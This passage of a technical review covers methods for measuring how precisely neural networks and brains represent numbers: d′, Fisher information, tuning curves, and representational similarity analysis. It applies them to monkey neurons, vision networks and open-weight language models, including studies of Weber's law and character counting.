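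Different natural sources of variation could also give conflicting precision estimates. One model's hidden states might shift more when the surrounding sentence changes, while another's might shift more when "48" becomes "forty-eight". For a model that accepts images, the researcher could vary the positions, sizes and colours of the objects.

None of these sources is correct in general. Varying the carrier sentence tests whether a number's representation is stable across contexts, but some of the resulting variation isn't error. It is useful for a model to represent 48 apples and 48 degrees differently, and its later layers may be able to correct for the difference. The estimate also depends on how varied the sentences are. The five sentences in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* gave very consistent results, with average agreement of 0.95 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is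 perfect. A d′ based on such similar sentences would probably be very high, and would be a poor guide to the model's precision on ordinary text.

Paraphrases are the obvious choice for predicting how reliable a model is when its input is reworded. Added noise is convenient because the researcher controls its size, but it may push the hidden states into positions that no real text produces. A sensible study would report results for at least two sources of variation and check whether the models rank in the same order under each.

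Models of the brain raise a similar issue. *Discriminating Natural Image Statistics from Neuronal Population Codes* related simulated neurons to human perception by assuming that the neurons fired with Poisson noise, a standard kind of randomness. According to the paper, an earlier model had no explicit account of this randomness, which made human performance hard to interpret in terms of neural variability. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, describe how the amount of noise can change which stimulus a group of neurons represents most precisely.

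### Comparing models of different sizes

Raw distances between hidden states have no common unit across models. Measuring the distance between the states for 48 and 50 is therefore not a general way to avoid the noise problem, though it may be useful within one layer of one model. If an engineer multiplied all of a layer's outputs by 10 and divided the weights applied to them by 10, the model would give the same answers, but every distance in that layer would be ten times larger. Models also differ in their activation norm, the typical length of a hidden state, for reasons that may have nothing to do with precision.

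Distance also increases with a model's width, the number of entries in its hidden state. If the hidden states for two numbers differ by 0.01 in every entry, the distance between them is 0.32 in a model with 1,024 entries and 0.64 in one with 4,096. The effect is smaller for models of similar width. Llama's 4,096 entries would give distances about 7% larger than the 3,584 entries of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

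Dividing each state by its length removes the overall scale, but it can make the differences between numbers look small, however reliable those differences are. This happens when all of a model's states share a large common component, because they then point in nearly the same direction.

The multivariate d′ avoids these problems when the noise comes from the model's own responses to varied text. Multiplying every state by 10 multiplies both Δμ and the standard deviations by 10, so d′ stays the same. Shrinkage weakens this protection somewhat if the entries have very different scales. Added noise removes it unless the researcher adjusts the noise to each model, because equal independent noise in every entry makes d′ the raw distance divided by a constant.

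*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* defines "local precision" as one divided by the raw distance between the hidden states for neighbouring values. This measure has no noise term, so it cannot be converted into a threshold. It also rises as neighbouring states move closer together, even though closer states are harder to tell apart for a fixed amount of noise.

### Fisher information

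Researchers can use Fisher information to measure precision at every number without choosing pairs. In general, it is defined using the probability of each possible response given a stimulus value, and it measures how sharply the logarithm of that probability curves around the true value, on average. When the curve is sharp, even slightly wrong values fit the response poorly, so an observer can estimate the true value closely.

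If the noise follows a bell curve whose covariance does not change with the value, the Fisher information at *s* is

*J*(*s*) = *f*′(*s*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *f*′(*s*),

where *f*′(*s*) is the rate at which the average state changes with *s*. This is the formula for d′² with the difference between two averages replaced by a rate of change. For two values a small distance δ apart, d′ is about δ√*J*. When the noise is less well behaved, the same expression still gives the best precision that a linear readout could achieve.

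In the logarithmic example, the average response is ln *s*, which changes at a rate of 1/*s*, so √*J* is 1/(0.15*s*). The smallest detectable difference is proportional to 1/√*J*, and therefore to *s*, as Weber's law states.

### Why an efficient code might follow Weber's law

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, derive Weber's law from how often different values occur. They imagine *N* neurons limited to a combined average of *R* spikes, or electrical pulses, per second. Each neuron responds most strongly to one preferred value and less to values further away. The task is to spread the neurons over the possible values so that their responses carry as much information as possible.

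Let *p*(*s*) be the frequency of value *s*, *q*(*s*) the density of neurons that prefer values near it, and *g*(*s*) their peak firing rate. Where the neurons are twice as dense, Ganguli and Simoncelli make each neuron's response curve half as wide, which also makes it twice as steep. Fisher information depends on the square of the steepness, so

*J*(*s*) ∝ *q*(*s*)² *g*(*s*).

When noise is low, the information the neurons carry depends on the average of log *J*(*s*), weighted by *p*(*s*). Adding a little density at *s* raises this average by 2*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) per unit of density. In the best arrangement this ratio is the same everywhere, since otherwise moving neurons from one value to another would raise the average. The density of neurons is therefore proportional to the frequency of the stimulus, *q*(*s*) = *N p*(*s*). By a similar argument, the peak firing rate is the same for every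 neuron.

√*J*(*s*) is therefore proportional to *p*(*s*), and the discrimination threshold is proportional to 1/*p*(*s*). If frequency falls as 1/*s*, the threshold grows in proportion to *s*.

The result depends on what "efficient" means. If the neurons instead minimise the average squared threshold, the threshold in Ganguli and Simoncelli's formula is proportional to *p*(*s*) to the power −1/4. With the same 1/*s* frequencies, a number 16 times larger would then have a threshold only twice as large. Weber's law could also have a different origin. In *What does Weber's law tell us about spike statistics?*, Shouval, Agarwal and Gavornik (2012) hypothesise that perceptual errors come from variability in spike counts and ask what statistics would produce the law. If the average response grows linearly with *s* and the noise grows in proportion, the thresholds are much the same as for a logarithmic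 response with constant noise.

Numbers in text only roughly meet the condition. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in web documents and found that frequency fell as *n* to the power −0.77, which it treats as close enough to 1/*n* for approximately logarithmic compression. But with that exponent, Ganguli and Simoncelli's formula would make the relative threshold at 1,000 only about a third of that at 10, a large departure from Weber's law. A language model also has no limited budget of spikes and no internal noise, so the derivation offers at most an analogy for why its hidden states might be compressed.

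### Neural and behavioural thresholds in monkeys

*The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) is a famous precedent for predicting behaviour from neural precision. Three monkeys watched a field of flickering dots for two seconds. A certain share of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest appeared at random. The monkeys reported the direction by moving their eyes. During the task, the researchers recorded one neuron at a time in area MT, a part of the visual cortex where most neurons respond to a preferred direction of motion. They matched the size, position, speed and direction of the display to each neuron.

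To calculate a neuron's threshold, they found the chance that a randomly chosen response to motion in its preferred direction contained more spikes than a response to motion in the opposite direction. This simulates an observer who compares the neuron's response with that of an otherwise identical neuron that prefers the opposite direction. The threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for 82% of choices to be correct. In one session, the threshold was 4.4% for the neuron and 6.1% for the monkey.

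Across 216 neurons, the neural threshold averaged 1.19 times the behavioural one. For 109 of them, the curve relating accuracy to the share of moving dots was statistically indistinguishable from the monkey's. The neurons were about as sensitive when the monkey only had to keep its eyes still and could ignore the motion, so their sensitivity didn't depend on the monkey using the information.

Although the neural and behavioural thresholds matched closely on average, the neural threshold was a weak predictor of the behavioural one across experiments, with a correlation of only 0.29. The monkey's identity and the size, position and speed of the display explained 43.8% of the variation in behavioural thresholds. Adding the neural threshold raised this to 45.8%, a real but very small gain in incremental validity. Britten and colleagues point out that neurons vary widely in sensitivity, while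 a monkey's performance under given conditions is fairly constant.

Comparing the three monkeys is more like comparing AI models, and the result looks better here. The monkeys' order by average neural threshold matched their order by behaviour, though with only three animals the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

The close match was also puzzling, because a monkey has many relevant neurons and averaging their responses should cancel much of their noise. When Britten and colleagues simulated pools of 16 independent neurons, the threshold fell to a quarter of the monkeys'. They suggested that either the monkeys relied on very few neurons or the neurons shared much of their noise.

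Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, then recorded pairs of neurons at the same time and found an average noise correlation of 0.12. That sounds negligible, but it severely limits the benefit of pooling. If *n* neurons carry the same signal and every pair has a noise correlation of ρ, the d′ of their average is

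d′(*n*) = d′(1) × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

With a ρ of 0.12, even an unlimited number of neurons would do no better than about eight independent ones.

Later theory refined this, because the average correlation matters less than the direction of the shared noise. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that noise that looks exactly like a change in the stimulus cannot be averaged away, however many neurons an observer reads. Such noise is hard to find in small recordings. According to *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, the information in *N* neurons is

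*I*(*N*) = 1 / (1/(*cN*) + 1/*I*∞),

where *c* is the contribution of each neuron and *I*∞ is the ceiling. If *c* is 1 and the ceiling is 1,000, then 50 neurons carry 47.6 units, which is easy to mistake for unlimited growth. At 1,000 neurons the total is only half of what unlimited growth would give.

Whether real brains have such a ceiling is disputed. Earlier studies reported one, but Moosavi and colleagues concluded that shared noise slows the growth of information without stopping it. They analysed the responses of roughly 17,000 to 21,000 neurons in each of five mice viewing striped patterns at slightly different angles. In one mouse, they estimated that quadrupling the number of neurons would eventually double the information, approximately.

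The original match between neurons and behaviour also depends on the task. *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area* used overlapping patterns that could look like one moving surface or two. MT neurons' thresholds averaged 12.4 times the behavioural threshold in one monkey and 15.9 times in the other. One likely reason is that the motion often didn't suit the neuron being recorded, whereas Britten and colleagues had tailored every display to that neuron.

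To find where the noise came from, they also repeated exactly the same pattern of dots on every trial of a given condition for 56 neurons. The responses varied as much as when the patterns differed. A later analysis, *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, found that differences between dot patterns do contribute to the variability. Even so, some of the noise arises in the monkey's own neurons and can affect its choices. A researcher who measures a language model's d′ across sentences and then tests the model on one fixed sentence is comparing its behaviour with a d′ that includes noise absent from the test.

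## Reading the tuning curves of single units

A d′ for a whole hidden state doesn't show what individual units contribute. Neuroscientists often start by plotting the tuning curve of a single neuron, and interpretability researchers now do the same with AI models. In a language model, the unit is usually one artificial neuron in a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons whose combined output the model adds to the hidden state.

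### Fitting a tuning curve

As when measuring d′, the researcher puts each number into the same set of sentences. She then plots the unit's average activation at the number's last token against the number. Some units are monotonic, meaning that their activation only rises or only falls as the number grows. Others are bell-shaped, with a peak at one number. The usual model of a bell-shaped unit is

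*r*(*n*) = *b* + *a* exp(−(*n* − μ)² / 2σ²),

where *b* is the baseline activation, *a* is the height of the peak above it, μ is the preferred value and σ is the width. To fit the curve on a logarithmic axis, the researcher replaces *n* with ln *n* and μ with ln μ.

A tuning width measured on a logarithmic axis is relative to the unit's preferred value. For a unit with a preferred value of 20 and a logarithmic width of 0.3, the points one width from the peak are 14.8 and 27.0, so the curve looks lopsided on a linear axis. If the preferred value is 200, those points are 148 and 270. Under Weber's law, widths should grow in proportion to the preferred value on a linear axis and stay constant on a logarithmic one.

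Both versions have four parameters, so neither is more flexible. The researcher fits each one to half of the sentences and calculates R², the share of the variation it explains, on the other half. A published tuning curve should include this held-out R², the preferred value, the width and the axis. If the sentences are very similar, holding out some of the numbers is a harder test than holding out some of the sentences.

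A unit whose tuning curve peaks at the smallest or largest number tested may be monotonic. If so, testing a wider range of numbers would move its "preferred value".

A unit's preferred value is also a poor guide to which values it distinguishes best, as Yarrow and Seriès warn, because a bell curve is almost flat near its peak. If a unit prefers 50 and has a width of 10 on a linear axis, its activation above baseline changes by 2% of the peak height between 48 and 50, but by 12% between 58 and 60. With constant noise, the unit separates 58 from 60 about six times as well as it separates 48 from 50.

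### Why narrow curves need not mean high precision

A narrow curve has steep sides, so the unit's activation changes more between neighbouring stimulus values. But narrow curves cover fewer values, so fewer units respond to each value. *Neuronal Tuning* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 1999) showed that the balance between these effects depends on how many dimensions the stimulus has.

Imagine many units with bell-shaped curves of width σ, with preferred values evenly scattered over a space of *D* dimensions. Each responding unit contributes Fisher information in proportion to the square of its steepness, which is proportional to 1/σ². The number of units that respond to a given stimulus is proportional to σ to the power *D*. The total is therefore

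*J* ∝ σ^*D* × 1/σ² = σ^(*D* − 2).

With one dimension, halving the width of the tuning curves doubles the Fisher information, which raises d′ for two close values by 41%. With two dimensions the information stays the same, and with three it halves.

The rule assumes that the number of units, their peak activation and their noise stay the same when the width of the tuning curves changes. The curves must also be equally wide in every dimension, narrow compared with the range of stimuli, and wide enough to overlap without gaps. The noise in different units must be independent or correlated only in certain ways.

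*Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves* (Pouget and colleagues, 1999) concluded that in general nobody can tell whether narrow tuning curves are better without knowing the covariance of the noise. The curves also need to overlap. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* found that sharply tuned neurons contributed more information in large groups of neurons, but sharpness made hardly any difference in small groups, which can't cover all the stimuli. In *Learning what matters*, which simulated learning in the cortex, the network with sharper curves had slightly less Fisher information than the control network, at about 36,000 against 38,000.

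Language models are unlikely to meet all of these conditions. For example, a unit might respond to both a quantity and the kind of object counted, which adds a dimension. So a researcher who finds narrower number tuning in one model than in another still has to calculate d′ from many units together to find out which model is more precise.

### Number units in monkeys and vision networks

In the early 2000s, Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller described neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex that responded most strongly to a particular number of dots. The neurons' tuning curves were more symmetrical on a compressed scale, such as a logarithmic one, than on a linear one. According to the review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, studies have also found monotonic coding, in which responses consistently rise or fall as the number increases, in the parietal cortex and in artificial networks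 that learned to reconstruct pictures of objects.

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for units with bell-shaped tuning curves in a vision network that had learned only to classify photographs. They showed the network 336 pictures of dots, covering 16 different numbers from 1 to 30. The pictures came in three sets, which controlled for dot size, total area, density and outline in different ways. A unit counted as number-selective if its activation differed significantly between numbers but not between the three sets, and if the two factors did not interact. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) were number-selective.

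Nasr and colleagues averaged the curves of units with the same preferred number and fitted bell curves to the averages on linear, square-root, cube-root and logarithmic scales. The three nonlinear scales all fitted better than the linear one, with no significant differences among them. The width of the curves correlated strongly with preferred number on the linear scale (0.96) but not significantly on the logarithmic scale (0.20), which is consistent with Weber's law. A small network trained on the selective units' activations could judge whether two new pictures had the same number of dots with 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

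*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) repeated the analysis with more pictures. Nasr and colleagues had used seven for each combination of number and picture set. With 20, the share of selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. Zhang and Wu concluded that the original finding came from too small a sample.

Chance probably doesn't fully explain this result, though. At the significance level used, about 1% of units would pass by chance even if none responded to number, and that share would stay near 1% however many pictures were used. A fall to zero must come from the other part of the test, which rejects any unit with a detectable response to dot size, spacing or shape. More pictures make small responses to these features easier to detect. The rejected units may well have responded to number as well as to these features, but that still counts against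 calling them abstract number detectors. Researchers should therefore report how large the unwanted effects are, instead of treating "not significant" as "absent".

### What tuning in untrained networks implies

Number tuning also appears in untrained networks. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of the vision network AlexNet and still found number-selective units. Kim and colleagues published a full study, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, in 2021. A summary by KAIST, their university, attributes such abilities to the statistical complexity of the network's wiring. When Zhang and Wu gave the network used by Nasr and colleagues random weights, 12.8% of its units passed the original test, a higher share than in the trained network.

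Random weights can plausibly produce such tuning because pictures with more dots usually contain more edges. Some random units will respond more as the edges increase and others will respond less, and a unit that combines both signals can peak at an intermediate number of dots.

A trained network's tuning may still differ from an untrained network's. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that preferred numbers in an untrained network cluster at the two ends of the range and that the units' average responses are more variable than in a trained one. Anyone using tuning as evidence of a learned ability therefore needs an untrained network of the same design as a baseline, and should compare the whole distribution of curves as well as the number of tuned units.

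Even tuning that comes from training is a weak guide to ability. Brandes, Groot and Alhama, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, trained networks to name everyday objects, to report how many objects a picture contained, or to do both. They then applied much the same selectivity test with 16,000 pictures:

- The network trained only on objects had the most selective units (0.39%) but was poor at reporting number.
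- The network trained only on number had just 0.05%, all tuned to 28 or 30, yet it scored 0.64 out of 1 on pictures like its training data.
- The network trained on both had 0.19% and scored 0.69.

The proportion of selective units would have been a poor way to rank these networks. Some of the percentages may be low because the test is strict with so many pictures, but the number-trained network clearly didn't need units that could pass it. Brandes and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many units. They also cite *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, in which Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) found that number was easier to read from an object-trained network after they excluded its number-selective units.

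Conversely, a network can have many units tuned to number on familiar pictures and still be unreliable out of distribution. Zhang and Wu trained a network on the dot pictures themselves. It was 95.6% accurate on new pictures of the same kind, and about 60% of its units passed the selectivity test even with 100 pictures per combination. When they made the dots vary 50% more in size, accuracy remained at 95.3% for a single dot but fell to 36.3% for 30 dots.

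### Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line will break, a model must determine how many characters the line already contains, the document's maximum line width, and whether the next word fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

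The units were dictionary features rather than neurons. Dictionary features are patterns learned by a separate network, here 10 million of them, so that adding a few together approximately reproduces the model's activity on any token. Ten of these features had smooth tuning curves for the number of characters since the last line break. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The curves were wider at higher counts, much like number tuning in animals.

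For most counts, two neighbouring features are active, one fading as the other grows. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, or one-dimensional manifold. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between these averages. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts further apart than a straight line of the same overall size would, and it uses far fewer dimensions than the 150 needed to give every count its own.

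This case also shows that bell-shaped units and a monotonic readout can coexist. Although the features rise and fall, a linear probe on the hidden states after the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Another set of probes, which chose among the 150 possible counts, had a typical error of 5 characters. Gurnee and colleagues take this error as a sign of some noise in the representation, consistent with the broad tuning curves.

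Two further experiments tested whether the model uses the curve. Erasing the dimensions that contain the curve greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average state for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line.

### Which open models had the tuning and which could do the task

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated the study on open-weight models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged, and how well a linear probe could predict the character position from the model's hidden states.

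| Model | Breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Individual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | Hill-shaped, peaks along the whole line |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (range for family) | 0.491 | Not examined |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | Not examined |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | Not examined |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | Not examined |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range for family) | 0.363 | Tuned to position, but less cleanly |

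Llama-3.1-8B also had clean hill-shaped features, including one that peaked near character 62, and a probe R² of 0.791.

Better tuning goes with better performance at the extremes of the table, but not in the middle. The smaller of the two Pythia models has a slightly higher R², yet the larger one predicts nearly twice as many breaks. Gemma-3-4B does well despite a low R². Across the six models, the rank correlation between R² and accuracy is about 0.49, and six models are too few to distinguish that from zero. GPT-2 has features that peak at positions along the whole line, although its family predicts fewer than one in five of the breaks.

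The accuracy figure includes only places where a break belongs, so breaking lines too early doesn't lower it. A linear probe can miss information that lies along a curve. Besides tracking the position, the model must infer the line width and the length of the next word, and the smaller Pythia may be unable to do one of these.

Within a single model, the curve and the ability can develop together. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small language model to predict line breaks at one fixed width. The counting curve emerged at about the time the model became accurate. Erasing the curve's dimensions had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape.

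### Number tuning in 17 language models

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) contains the widest survey of number tuning so far, covering 17 open-weight models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The paper is mainly about steering (changing a model's output by adding a direction to its hidden states), but it also examines how MLP neurons respond to sentences of the form "The number is 17", for every number from 1 to 40.

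Wu and colleagues chose the neuron whose activation correlated most strongly with the number in one part of the data, then measured its correlation in the rest. Across 17 models, the best neuron's held-out *r* ranged from 0.68 to 0.98, far above chance in every model. Holding out data is essential when there are so many neurons to choose from. If a model had 400,000 neurons with random responses, the best of them would correlate with 20 tested numbers at about 0.85 by chance, and its correlation on other numbers would average zero.

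The shape of the curves depended on how Wu and colleagues selected the neurons. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation, every top neuron was monotonic, as expected, because a bell curve centred on 20 has almost no linear correlation with the numbers from 1 to 40. They classed a neuron as bell-shaped only if a quadratic curve, which can bend once, explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line. If a neuron has an *r* of 0.98, a straight line already explains about 96% of the variation, so a quadratic could add at most about 4 percentage points and the neuron could not be classed as bell-shaped.

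They ranked neurons by the held-out fit of a quadratic curve instead. Neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves now appeared in every model, with hundreds to thousands among all the well-tuned neurons. Their share of the top 30 varied widely.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Bell-shaped share of top 30 | Digit–word correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 17%, 20%, 23%, 43% | 0.64, 0.64, 0.65, 0.69 |
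| Mistral | 8, 24 | 17%, 40% | 0.60, 0.70 |
| Phi | 3.8, 14 | 13%, 27% | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 | 9, 27 | 23%, 0% | 0.69, 0.51 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 10%, 3%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.55, 0.45, 0.46, 0.38, 0.01, 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 0% | 0.64 |

The quadratic rule favours broad curves, although Wu and colleagues call it "shape-agnostic". Over the numbers from 1 to 40, a quadratic explains about 90% of the variation in a noiseless bell curve with a centre of 20 and a width of 8, but about 25% if the width is 2. Sharply tuned neurons would therefore rarely reach the top 30, so the zeros in the table don't show that a model lacks them.

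The share of bell-shaped tuning curves also doesn't seem to measure capability. It rises with model size in Llama, Mistral and Phi but falls in Gemma and Qwen3, and it is higher in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters than in a Qwen model with 72 billion.

The last column of the table comes from a test of whether the neurons respond to quantity or to particular digits. Wu and colleagues took all the well-tuned bell-shaped neurons they had found using digits, showed the models the same numbers as words, such as "seventeen", and correlated each neuron's two tuning curves. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, with a peak near 18, had a correlation of 0.96. The average correlation was 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for randomly chosen neurons. Some of the tuning in those families seems to carry over from digits to words, though the margin over random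 neurons was modest in the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model.

Most Qwen models did worse, and in Qwen3-14B the correlation was close to zero. A test using only digits would have shown strong number tuning in that model too, because with digits the best neuron's held-out correlation was high in all 17 models.

The number sentences can't be used to measure how precise any of these neurons are, because each number appeared in only one carrier sentence per format, leaving no variation between sentences from which to calculate d′. Wu and colleagues do report d′ for how well a single neuron separates sentences about one concept, such as Paris, from other sentences. In a representative model, this d′ was about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons but only about 2 on new data. For several concepts, d′ on new data was below the baseline from sham concepts.

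### An order of checks for a tuning claim

These checks run roughly from cheap to expensive, so a claim that fails an early one doesn't need the rest.

1. Choose the numbers, sentences and selection rule before looking at any curves. Vary the sentences and match the length of the numerals, as for d′. Space the numbers evenly on a logarithmic axis, so that units tuned to small numbers get enough data.
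2. Select units with half of the data and draw their curves with the other half. A rule that compares a unit's variation between numbers with its variation between sentences does not favour any one shape.
3. Fit a monotonic curve and both kinds of bell curve to every selected unit. List units with a peak at either end of the range separately.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with the number labels shuffled, and again on an untrained network of the same design. Only the excess over both baselines is evidence of something the model learned.
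5. Change the format, for example from digits to words, and compare the agreement between curves with that of randomly chosen units. For pictures, change the size and spacing of the objects.
6. Calculate a held-out d′ from many units together, including those with no obvious tuning, before saying anything about precision.
7. Disable the tuned units and measure the effect on a task that needs the number. Disabling equally many random units from the same layers gives the comparison.

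## Comparing representational geometry

A value of d′ describes one pair of numbers and a tuning curve describes one unit, whereas representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the whole pattern of distances among a set of stimuli between two systems. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it to neuroscience in 2008, partly because nobody knows which neuron in a monkey corresponds to which unit in a computer model. *Representational geometry* explains that matching them can be difficult and generally requires separate data. RSA doesn't require this match because it tests whether stimuli that are far apart in one system are also far apart in the other.

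### The procedure

1. Choose the stimuli, then record and average the hidden states for each one, as for d′.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of averages. The usual choices are the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance and the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two hidden states.
3. Put the distances in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table with one row and one column per stimulus. For *N* stimuli it contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 different pairs.
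4. Write down a theoretical RDM for each hypothesis. If a model spaces numbers linearly, the distance between *a* and *b* should be |*a* − *b*|. If it spaces them logarithmically, the distance should be |ln *a* − ln *b*|. The RDM of another model or a brain can take the place of a theoretical one.
5. Rank the distances in each RDM and correlate the ranks. The measured distances then only have to be in the predicted order, not proportional to the predictions.
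6. Check the correlation against chance with a Mantel test.

For the numbers 1, 2, 10 and 20, the two theoretical RDMs contain these distances:

| Pair | Linear distance | Rank | Logarithmic distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 10 | 8 | 2 | 1.61 | 3 |
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 3 | 2.30 | 4.5 |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 4 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 20 | 18 | 5 | 2.30 | 4.5 |
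| 1 and 20 | 19 | 6 | 3.00 | 6 |

Equal distances share the average of their ranks. The correlation between the two columns of ranks is about 0.71. A model that spaced these numbers perfectly logarithmically would therefore score 1 against the logarithmic RDM and about 0.71 against the linear one. A high score for one hypothesis doesn't exclude the other, so researchers have to compare the two scores.

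More similar hypotheses are even harder to separate. If a model placed each number at its square root, its RDM would have a correlation of 0.97 with the RDM for logarithmic spacing.

The Mantel test is necessary because pairs share stimuli. If the hidden state for 20 is unusual, all three distances that involve 20 change together, so the six distances aren't six independent observations. An ordinary significance test would treat them as independent and find too many significant results. The Mantel test shuffles the stimulus labels in one RDM, which moves whole rows and columns, and recalculates the correlation. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the true labels do. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques*, for example, used 1,000 shuffles to test whether neurons' responses to objects on a screen reflected where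 the objects were.

Four numbers are too few for this test. They have only 24 possible orders, and reversing the order (swapping 1 with 20 and 2 with 10) leaves the logarithmic RDM unchanged. The reversed order therefore fits the data equally well, so the p-value can't fall below 2/24, or about 8%. With more numbers the test works, but a significant result shows only that the match is better than chance, and the linear RDM could easily pass too.

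### Logarithmic geometry in three models

Jon-Paul Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, from March 2026, applied this procedure to instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, which give 325 pairs, and 10,000 shuffles for each Mantel test. It also tested Llama and Mistral on 19 durations, from one second to one year, and 14 distances, from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

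The logarithmic RDM fitted Llama and Mistral better than the linear one did for numbers, durations and distances, at all 16 layers in the second half of each model. This held for both cosine and Euclidean distance. Correlations with the logarithmic RDM ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. At the best layers for numbers in Llama, they were 0.93 to 0.96, against 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear RDM. The linear correlations are far from zero, as expected, since the two theoretical RDMs overlap so much. The logarithmic RDM also fitted Qwen better, but its correlation peaked at 0.79, excluding the final layer, where the paper reports a suspected artefact.

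The paper acknowledges that a high correlation with the logarithmic RDM can't rule out other smooth compressions, but it also fitted a power law, in which each number *n* sits at *n* to the power β. An exponent of 1 would mean linear spacing, and 0.5 would mean square-root spacing. For numbers, the best exponent was about 0.01 in all three models, which is practically logarithmic. Nouns about as frequent as the numbers did not show the same gradual arrangement, so word frequency probably doesn't explain it.

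The paper also tested whether "local precision", the inverse of the distance between neighbouring test values, falls as numbers grow. The predicted fall appeared for numbers in Llama, at 31 of 33 layers, and for durations in both Llama and Mistral. It did not appear for physical distances, for numbers in Mistral, or at any of Qwen's 29 layers, so the test failed by Cacioli's preregistered standard.

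The spacing of the test values makes even the positive results hard to interpret. In a perfectly logarithmic arrangement, the step from 9 to 10 is 0.105 long and the step from 700 to 1,000 is 0.357, so the measure would be 3.4 times lower for the larger pair simply because the list skips the numbers in between. Correcting for the size of the logarithmic steps made the gradient almost flat everywhere, as logarithmic geometry predicts, but the paper labels this result exploratory.

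### Comparison accuracy did not follow the geometry

To measure behaviour, Cacioli asked the models to pick the larger of two quantities written in different ways, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

| Model | Peak correlation with logarithmic RDM | Comparison accuracy | Weber fraction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.93–0.96 | 78.5% | 0.201 (0.039–0.360) |
| Mistral | 0.93–0.96 | 74.8% | 0.529 (none given) |
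| Qwen | 0.79 | 83.9% | 0.179 (0.037–1.533) |

Qwen had the weakest logarithmic fit and the best accuracy. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign among them that a closer fit goes with more accurate comparisons. One reason may be that the RDMs came from numerals, and the hidden state for "36" isn't a measure of how well a model handles "three dozen".

The Weber fractions don't support a ranking of the models either. Llama's and Qwen's fall within the paper's human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but Qwen's interval runs from far better than human to a level at which one number would have to be two and a half times the other for the model to tell them apart. Llama's figure is also hard to reconcile with its raw accuracy on quantities that differed by 5%, which points to a threshold near 0.05. The published figure is corrected for answer position, which may explain some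 of the difference. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers than on their ratio, so a single Weber fraction describes it poorly.

The largest gap between geometry and behaviour was for durations and physical distances. Llama and Mistral scored between 47% and 50% on these comparisons, no better than guessing, although the logarithmic geometry was as strong as for numbers. Cacioli rightly cautions that the stimuli mixed units. To compare "1 year" with "200 days", a model has to convert units first. The hidden states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" differed, and equal amounts in different units had less similar hidden states than unequal amounts in the same unit. The registered plan called for a repeat with a single unit if this happened, but Cacioli did not run it. The models may be bad at converting units rather than at comparing durations.

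Mixed units could also have exaggerated the logarithmic pattern in the geometry. Short durations are usually given in seconds and long ones in days, so hidden states that encoded little more than the unit would still look roughly logarithmic.

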